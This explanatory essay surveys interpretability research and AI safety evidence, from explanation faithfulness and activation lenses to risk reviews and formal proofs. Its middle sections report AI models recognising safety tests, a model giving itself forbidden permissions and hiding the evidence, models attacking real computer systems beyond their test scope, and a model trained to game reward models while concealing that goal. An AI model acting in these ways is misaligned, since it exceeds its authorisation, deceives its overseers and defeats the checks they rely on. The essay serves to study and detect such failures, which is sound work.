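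Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some explanations nevertheless fit a network better than others as a matter of fact. They use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. If xᵢ is the list of activations at layer i, and sᵢ is what the explanation predicts for that layer, a faithful explanation keeps the difference between them small at every layer:

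sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

The clock and pizza methods can both get every sum right, but they produce different intermediate activations, so at most one of them accurately describes a network that uses a single method. This is a good reply to the objection that a network's behaviour never determines how it works, because researchers can observe much more than behaviour.

It is less effective against the problem of the two readings. Someone has to decide which of the activations 0, 1 and 2 count as "true" before comparing them with "at least one statement is true", and that choice allowed both readings to fit. More tests would help, such as forcing the neuron from 1 to 2, a difference that "at least one" ignores, and seeing whether the rest of the network responds. If it does, "at least one" is an incomplete description. If the network also responds to a change from 0 to 1, which "both" ignores,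 then "both" is incomplete too. The better description, which neither researcher had proposed, would then be that the neuron counts the true statements.

Full mechanistic understanding doesn't require a single correct account. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature or by the motion of its molecules, and both descriptions are true. But two complete accounts of a model would undermine such understanding if they passed every test people could run and still disagreed about what the model would do in some new situation. The networks with many explanations were tiny, and the tests were the ones researchers ordinarily use, so nobody knows whether many accounts of a large model would pass stricter tests.

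### The part of a model that can be put into words

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model could put into words (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Autoencoders, by contrast, are meant to rebuild all of a model's activations.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the final layer, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

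J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

For a particular list of activations h, they then calculated:

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

U is the model's table for turning its final activations into a score for each word or word fragment, norm puts the numbers on a standard scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that h, on average, makes the model more likely to say at some point. The researchers used an average because they wanted to find concepts the model could mention if the occasion arose, not only those it was about to mention.

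In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither number.

They also tested whether the patterns behind these readings affected what the model did. They told the model to think of a sport, and just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

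To see how much of the model's activity the lens covers, the researchers approximated each list of activations with the patterns for a small number of words, usually no more than 25. These approximations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers also split the model's representations of individual concepts into a part the lens can read and a part it can't. The readable part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Variance depends on the square of a pattern's length, so a part with 7% of the variance is still about a quarter as long as the whole.

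The model's reports of what it was thinking depended almost entirely on the small, readable part. The researchers repeated the sports experiment with many categories and counted how often the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers. It did so 59% of the time when they swapped the readable parts of two concepts, and 5% of the time when they swapped the much larger unreadable parts, adjusted to the same strength. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped the change from spreading into the readable part.

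Some of the rest appears to be routine processing that the model uses without being able to mention it. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. When they suppressed the readable part altogether, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Tense is a familiar concept, so activity outside the lens isn't necessarily alien to people.

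The 10% figure doesn't mean that people now understand 10% of Claude. The lens shows which concepts are present at a given moment, but not how the model computed them or what it will do with them next. It covers mainly concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and its readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. But the swapping experiment showed that variance is a poor guide to importance, so the lens may reveal more of what people care about than 10% suggests.

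Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an October 2026 version of the method that groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

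In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of explaining whole networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits.

Part of the explanation is that a complete account has proved difficult, and the rest is urgency. Like Pachocki, the team is concerned that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this, which its outputs may not reveal.

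The team still expects to learn a lot. It is working on monitors that detect unspoken bad intentions, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and studying how models generalise from their training. It also wants to describe a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, without necessarily listing every component. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool in May that translates activations into text, and such tools work well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on them. But Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, which leaves them well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

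The change is significant because few groups had tried harder to explain a large model completely, or had better access to one. It is evidence that a complete explanation isn't close, but much weaker evidence that one is impossible, since most of the team's reasons for the change would have applied even if the original project had been going well.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements before they could deliver many of the expected benefits. The group included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the open problems.

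In their November 2026 survey, they ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it can help, and works best as one method among many, alongside behavioural testing. But they say it isn't clear that today's methods for understanding models are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural methods miss. They also warn that partial or mistaken explanations can give people false confidence. They write that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

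### What a complete explanation would have to pass

Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% is the lowest in this debate, but it means little unless someone says what it is a percentage of. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

One possible measure is Bushnaq's comparison, in which researchers would replace a model's parts with their explanations of those parts, run the result, and estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performed equally well. If it took 0.01% of the computing power used to train the original, they could say they had explained 0.01% of the model by this measure. Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, the avoidable part of the modified model's error would then be about four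 times the original's.

The replacement would have to cover the whole model at once, because small losses add up. If replacing each layer reduced the effective computing power by 10%, and these losses multiplied, replacing 30 layers would leave 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

The explanation also has to be shorter than a record of what the model does, because an exact copy of the model would get a perfect score on this test without explaining anything. The modular addition task has 12,769 questions, each with 113 possible answers. Listing the right answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, per question, for a total of about 87,000 bits. An account of the five dials takes far fewer bits, which shows that it captures a regularity instead of copying the results.

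A very short description, such as "It adds modulo 113", can be correct for every question and still leave out how the network does the addition. To rule out such descriptions, researchers would have to require faithfulness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, which means the explanation must predict the network's intermediate steps and what happens when someone changes them. They would also need to run the same procedure on a random network to check that it doesn't produce an equally impressive explanation.

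An explanation can perform well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. If it failed on one word in a million and raised the prediction error by 10 each time, the average error would rise by only 0.00001. A hidden trigger for harmful behaviour could be much rarer than that, so researchers would have to search deliberately for inputs on which the model and the explanation disagree.

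Finally, people would have to be able to use the explanation. To test this, researchers could give it to people who had never seen the model, then ask them to predict its behaviour on new inputs and the effects of changes to its parts. They should do better than people who had read only the inputs, which testingthewaters would also require. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, similarly argued in reply to Bushnaq that researchers should judge features by how well people can explain when they are active, as well as by how much of the model's performance they preserve.

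The explanation of the modular addition network would do well on most of these tests. Nobody has yet produced an explanation of a commercial language model that could replace the whole network and be tested in the same way.

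## Does partial understanding catch the failures that matter?

Companies nevertheless release new language models every few months, so they rely on partial understanding. There is now a short record of what that understanding has revealed and what it has missed.

### A hidden goal that researchers planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers tested whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to give whatever answers it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. The model had learned, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that didn't need any. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

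Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and didn't find the goal. The successful teams credited sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got the model to reveal its goal.

Neel Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. One member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues then formed their own team and did less well, so the result may have depended as much on the investigator as on the tool.

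It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to interpretability. The team that failed had neither the parameters nor the training data, which included documents about the preferences the model was exploiting. The experiment also involved only one model with one flaw.

A search for a planted flaw is easier to judge than a search for a natural one because somebody knows the answer. Marks and his colleagues could score each team as right or wrong. When a company searches a new model and finds no hidden goal, the model may not have one, or the search may have missed it. False alarms are also hard to recognise, since a skilled investigator can find a plausible but wrong explanation for odd behaviour that has an innocent cause.

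Planted flaws may also be easier to find. Researchers create them with training data written for the purpose, which could leave clearer traces than a tendency that builds up over millions of ordinary examples. A tougher version of the experiment would include some models with no flaws, so researchers could count false alarms as well as misses.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic found a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody had planted. The model had a perfect record in tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model recognised when it was being tested, and was much better at this than earlier models.

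Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for the pattern of activations that tracked this. The method was simple enough that Nanda affectionately calls it "incredibly stupid". The researchers compared the activations for a prompt such as "you're in a test" with those for a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user":

v = activations(test) − activations(real user)

Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, with (3, 5) for the first prompt and (1, 5) for the second. Then v is (2, 0). Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and what remains is roughly the model's representation of being in a test. The researchers then ran the safety tests again and subtracted this pattern from the activations h as the model worked:

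h′ = h − αv

The number α sets how strongly the researchers suppress the pattern. Suppressing it raised the model's rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%.

This is probably the clearest success for partial understanding so far. The behavioural test results were reassuring, but evidence from inside the model showed that they were misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the case as the motivating example for its pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

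Safety tests contain unusual temptations, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves for ordinary users. Subtracting a pattern can also disturb a model in unintended ways, which could cause some of the misbehaviour. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random patterns of the same size. The researchers also had to suspect that the model could recognise tests before they could write the two prompts, so the method offers little help with problems nobody has thought of.

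Test recognition remained a concern with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's assessment was, because test recognition might have weakened the results. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected there was more.

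### Innocent tidying or concealment?

Interpretability can also help explain misbehaviour that other methods have revealed. Nanda imagines that a model is caught putting a serious security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the code or might just be confused, and he doubts people would respond properly without a rigorous case for one or the other.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's researchers caught Claude Mythos Preview giving itself permission to edit something it wasn't supposed to touch. The model then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying.

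Patterns associated with "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active inside the model. A tool that translates activations into text described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This evidence made concealment a more likely explanation than the one the model gave.

The model's actions already looked suspicious, since it didn't need to give itself the permission just to tidy up. The internal evidence added information about the purpose of the cleanup, but it isn't conclusive. A pattern for concealment might be active because the model represented how its action would look, even if it wasn't trying to conceal anything. The two tools also read the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. A stronger test would be to suppress the concealment pattern and check whether the model still removed the evidence.

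Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

### Break-ins that took months to explain

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

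In one incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially treated the incidents mainly as an operational problem, describing them in July as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*).

In September, Anthropic reached a different conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. To test the original explanation, the researchers changed the transcript so that it left less doubt that the systems were real. Even then, Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the whole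 explanation, weakening that belief should have stopped the attacks.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and here it supported the wrong explanation. An experiment on the model's inputs exposed the mistake. The mistake also had consequences outside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who had challenged Anthropic's conduct on regulation. One was that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

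A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so no misconfiguration can explain the incident. In nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

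In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. Knowing about a tendency is evidently not enough to prevent the harm it can cause, at least when nobody has checked whether the test environment is connected to the internet.

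### A record can look clean because nobody has looked

Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed other transcripts in which models also had internet access. When researchers came across these in August, they found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report during those months. It wrote that the model's weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in its conclusion. The January break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR. But it shows that incidents can remain unknown because nobody has looked for them, and the 3/n rule works only if somebody notices every failure.

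Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it looked for signs of internet access and might miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

Safeguards can fail unnoticed as well. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to reduce the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A plan that relies on several layers of protection needs someone to keep checking that each layer is switched on.

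### When two detectors miss the same things

Nanda once hoped that researchers might understand so much of a model that the unexplained part would be too small to contain deception, but he no longer expects this. He told 80,000 Hours that no method, including interpretability, could guarantee that a neural network isn't deceptive, and compared such a guarantee to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He still thinks interpretability can be useful as one method among several.

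Developers could try to avoid the problem by running only the parts of a model they can explain, which would remove any unexplained mechanism for deception. So far, though, models rebuilt from their explained features perform much worse than the originals. The features also have exact numerical values that their labels don't describe, so even the part researchers think they understand might contain information nobody has noticed.

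A second method is useful to the extent that it catches flaws the first one misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% if they fail independently, 5% if the second misses half of what the first missed, and 10% if both miss the same flaws.

Detectors can fail together even if they work in completely different ways, simply because some flaws are harder to find. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy, and each detector misses only 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each detector misses 91% of those. Each detector still misses 10% overall:

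0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

But even if the detectors err independently on flaws of the same difficulty, the share that gets past both is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

Together, the two detectors miss 8.3% of flaws, compared with 1% if they were independent. Adding a third detector of the same kind lowers the share missed only to about 7.5%, whereas three independent detectors would miss 0.1%. If the flaws that are hard to detect are also the most dangerous, adding layers could greatly improve the average detection rate and still do little for safety.

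Some real methods seem to fail at different times. In a jailbreak, someone gets a model to comply with a harmful request by wording it to get round the model's training. Nanda and his colleagues found that the model often still represented the request as harmful, but the jailbreak disrupted the step from that representation to refusal. The ordinary probe that outperformed the autoencoders could therefore still detect such requests when the model failed to refuse them, though Nanda warns people not to be too impressed by its accuracy. Hardly anyone has had the chance to try to defeat such probes in everyday use.

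The Sonnet 4.5 case is also encouraging because the internal method worked where the behavioural tests failed. But deception is harder to catch this way. Researchers usually train a probe on examples they already recognise as deceptive, so both the behavioural tests and the probe could miss a new kind of deception.

To find out how much a second layer adds, researchers should test it only on flaws that the first layer missed. They can use planted flaws, but those may be easier to find than natural ones. To use natural flaws, they would need ones that their tests missed and somebody later discovered, and so far there are few of these.

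### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. It combines four lines of evidence for this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way the company trained the new models, and its assessment of the finished models. Taken alone, each line supports a conclusion of "unlikely" at most, and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

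Four moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness, and test recognition could be a shared weakness here. If it made earlier models look safer than they were and does the same for the new ones, it undermines both the first and last lines of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that test recognition may be more common than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

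Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three METR researchers, examined this part of the report in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

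The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the reviewers are right, the present level of safety will not last by default. A rough calculation shows why. Let u be the chance that a model has severe misalignment that every layer has missed, and let c be the chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophe:

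risk = u × c

Suppose u is 5% and c is one in a thousand, so the risk is one in 20,000. If a later model is capable enough to raise c to one half and u stays the same, the risk rises to one in 40. To bring it back to one in 20,000, developers would have to use detection and training to reduce u by a factor of 500, from 5% to 0.01%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the starting values, u has to fall by the same factor that c rises to keep the risk constant.

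A good track record could not show that u was so small, because companies have trained far too few such models to measure a rate of one in 10,000, and the models differ from one another. Researchers would need another kind of evidence, and an obvious place to look is inside the models.

The argument from limited capabilities also depends partly on alignment, because developers measure capabilities with tests, and a model that recognises a test might do worse than it could. Anthropic therefore has to argue separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and it lists the possibility that they do among the limitations of its report.

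The margin may already be shrinking. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had given METR much more information for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold that is supposed to serve as an early warning.

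### What would favour each side

People who think partial understanding is enough would have a much stronger case if researchers repeatedly found serious, naturally occurring flaws before release and later evidence confirmed them. Ideally, researchers would examine a model's activations, find a flaw that behavioural tests had missed, and predict in writing how it would show up in use. Someone else would check the prediction against records of what the model did. Having the predictions in writing beforehand would keep researchers from reading a known failure back into old data and would show how often they raised false alarms. The Sonnet 4.5 finding comes close, but the researchers confirmed it by rerunning the tests, not by observing the model in ordinary use.

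The strongest evidence for the opposing view would be a serious flaw that behavioural tests, monitoring of written reasoning and internal probes all missed while working as intended. The break-ins of 2026 don't quite fit. Anthropic and the UK institute had deliberately switched off safeguards, and Anthropic had failed to search some of the relevant transcripts, so these look more like cases where checks were missing than cases where working checks were defeated.

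But a company could give that excuse after any failure, since people can nearly always think of a check that someone should have carried out. Companies could make the question testable by stating in advance which layer should catch which kind of flaw, then recording which layers missed each minor flaw that reached users. If the same flaws kept getting past every layer, outsiders would have reason to expect that a dangerous one would too.

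## Must a human be the one who understands?

An explanation can be complete and correct even if no person has read all of it. If computers could check such an explanation of an AI system, people might get much of the safety they want from full understanding without understanding the system themselves. Mathematicians accepted something similar in November 2026.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A formal proof spells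 out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so computers usually check it, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The maintainers also exported the proof as plain data, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, and ran it through several independently written checkers.

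Lean's own checker is a small program called the kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in the kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the checker he built in response. It accepted Alpöge's theorem, and it comes with a proof, which relies on standard set theory, that it can't accept a false one.

People can therefore trust the theorem without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the proof. To cheat, an AI would have had to get a false step past every checker.

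Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offers a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still depends on 13 unproved statements. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, that passed the same kinds of check. The first explanation anyone finds may be far longer than necessary, and the same could be true of explanations of neural networks.

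### What people still have to understand

Checking of this kind works only if someone has stated exactly what the proof is supposed to show. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, where n ≥ 3

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a, b and c could all be zero, which makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, so a person has to notice the mistake. That is easy with one line, but when Buzzard wrote the post, a formal statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. He also looked at 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code didn't contain a statement of the paper's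 main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

The other requirement is a checker that people have good reason to trust, usually one much simpler than whatever produced the proof. So people still have to understand the claim and the check, even if they leave everything in between to machines.

The claim "this model is safe" doesn't yet meet either condition. Nobody has an exact definition of harm that covers everything a chatbot might be asked, which is also the main difficulty for guaranteed-safety proposals. A narrower claim, such as "this model never writes this particular password", can be exact. But if the model accepts inputs of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^4000 possible inputs, and no computer could try them all. To write a proof much shorter than a check of every input, someone would have to use facts about how the model works.

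### Proofs about a trained network

Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on a very small scale in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. In the main version, each input was four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there were 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They wanted to prove that a network was right on at least a certain percentage of these inputs. This claim is exact because everyone agrees on which number is largest.

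The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but no insight into the network, and each extra number in the input makes the proof 64 times as long.

A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism. These networks have one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The researchers could therefore consider three numbers at a time: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer) and one other. There are 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because the proof assumes the worst about every input it doesn't check individually.

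The researchers devised 102 ways of constructing proofs and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, and finding them seemed to require more understanding of the network. Guarantees were stronger when the account of the network's mechanism was more faithful. This suggests a way to measure understanding without relying on a reader. If two proofs guarantee the same accuracy, the shorter one probably makes better use of how the network works.

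Gross and colleagues also ran into a serious obstacle they call "compounding structureless errors". After they described the main pattern in a network's parameters, what remained was small and looked like noise. Noise has no pattern that could shorten a proof, so the proof has to allow for every error pushing the answer the wrong way. If there are 100 leftover errors, each of size 0.01, they add up to 1 in the worst case, but if their directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A large model has many layers, and each can magnify the errors from the one before, so the guarantee could soon become too weak to be useful, even if the model was almost always right.

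### Explanations scored by surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to relax the standard of proof by treating the leftover errors as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In this example, that means using 0.1 instead of 1.

The same approach could help estimate the probability of a disaster too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a disaster requires three internal safeguards to fail together, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the chance is one in a billion. If an explanation shows that two of the safeguards rely on the same signal and always fail together, the estimate rises to one in a million. Supporting the first figure by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, according to the 3/n rule.

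People would not need to be able to read these explanations. ARC hopes that one algorithm will find them and another will use them to calculate the estimates. That leaves the problem of telling good explanations from bad ones. Jacob Hilton proposed a score in his 2024 essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once you have it

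The length of an explanation and the surprise it leaves are both measured in bits, and a lower total is better. Without an explanation, the modular addition network's right answers carry about 87,000 bits of surprise. A list of those answers would leave nothing unexplained, but it would be about 87,000 bits long, so the total would not fall. A hypothetical explanation that took 3,000 bits to state and left 500 bits unexplained would lower the total to 3,500.

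A network might do something remarkable for no reason that anyone could state briefly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that in mathematics, an outrageous coincidence always has a reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of 3n zeros and ones and can also be run backwards.

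A few of these circuits never turn a string ending in n zeros into another string ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ strings with that ending, and a random output has the same ending with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The number of matches one would expect is therefore:

2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

The chance of no matches is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). When n is 10, the expected number of matches is 1,024, and the chance of none is about one in 10^445. Neyman conjectures that there is a fast checker that would accept a fairly short explanation for every circuit with no matches, but would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits. This requires less than a proof, because the checker is allowed to be wrong about a small share of circuits.

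Neyman did not prove the conjecture. Nobody has disproved it either, because a disproof would also show that P and NP, two classes of computing problem, are different, which is still an open question. Even if the conjecture is true, finding a short explanation could take far too long. The conjecture is also about reversible circuits, which trained networks are not.

Practical results so far are limited. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal numbers worked better than ordinary random testing, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked better still.

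### Translating activations into English

Other researchers have given up formal guarantees to get explanations that people can read now. They train language models to translate activations into ordinary English.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced one kind of translator, the activation oracle, in December 2025. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly modified copy of the model under study. The oracle answers questions about activations that researchers insert into its prompt. Training it requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers can tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to say what the model is talking about.

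Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles too, and found that simple changes to a question's wording could shift the oracles' scores by about 10% either way. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. A question can also hint at its answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian might make a plausible guess without using the activations.

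The main subject of their paper is the natural language autoencoder, which needs neither questions nor known answers. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Researchers run some text through the target model and record its activations, h, at one word or word fragment.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages.
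3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its best guess, ĥ, at the original activations.
4. The training program measures the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

The verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. The researchers score the pair as follows, where h̄ is the average of all the activations:

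score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The copies wrote nonsense at first because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore trained them beforehand on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without this training, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the score was rising. A rising score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are readable, let alone true.

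### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions contain many false claims. In one example, the target model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several neighbouring words. During training, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

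One reason is that a false detail doesn't lower the score if it makes no difference to the reconstruction. If the activations record that a passage is about a Korean dynasty but not which king it mentions, the reconstructor may produce the same numbers whichever king the description names.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how common this is with a publicly available autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly got worse for only about 2% of them, although the reconstructions were good overall. A good score is therefore weak evidence about any particular detail. The other 98% of the claims weren't necessarily false, since a true claim can also make no difference to the reconstruction. Dingeto warns that the test misses many claims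 that do matter, so 2% is a minimum.

A false claim can also improve the reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser mentions a red lantern whenever a story takes place at sea, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations for the sea in response. The score goes up, but a human reader would wrongly think the story contains a lantern. Dingeto calls such conventions private codes. He found them in all five standard training runs on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly.

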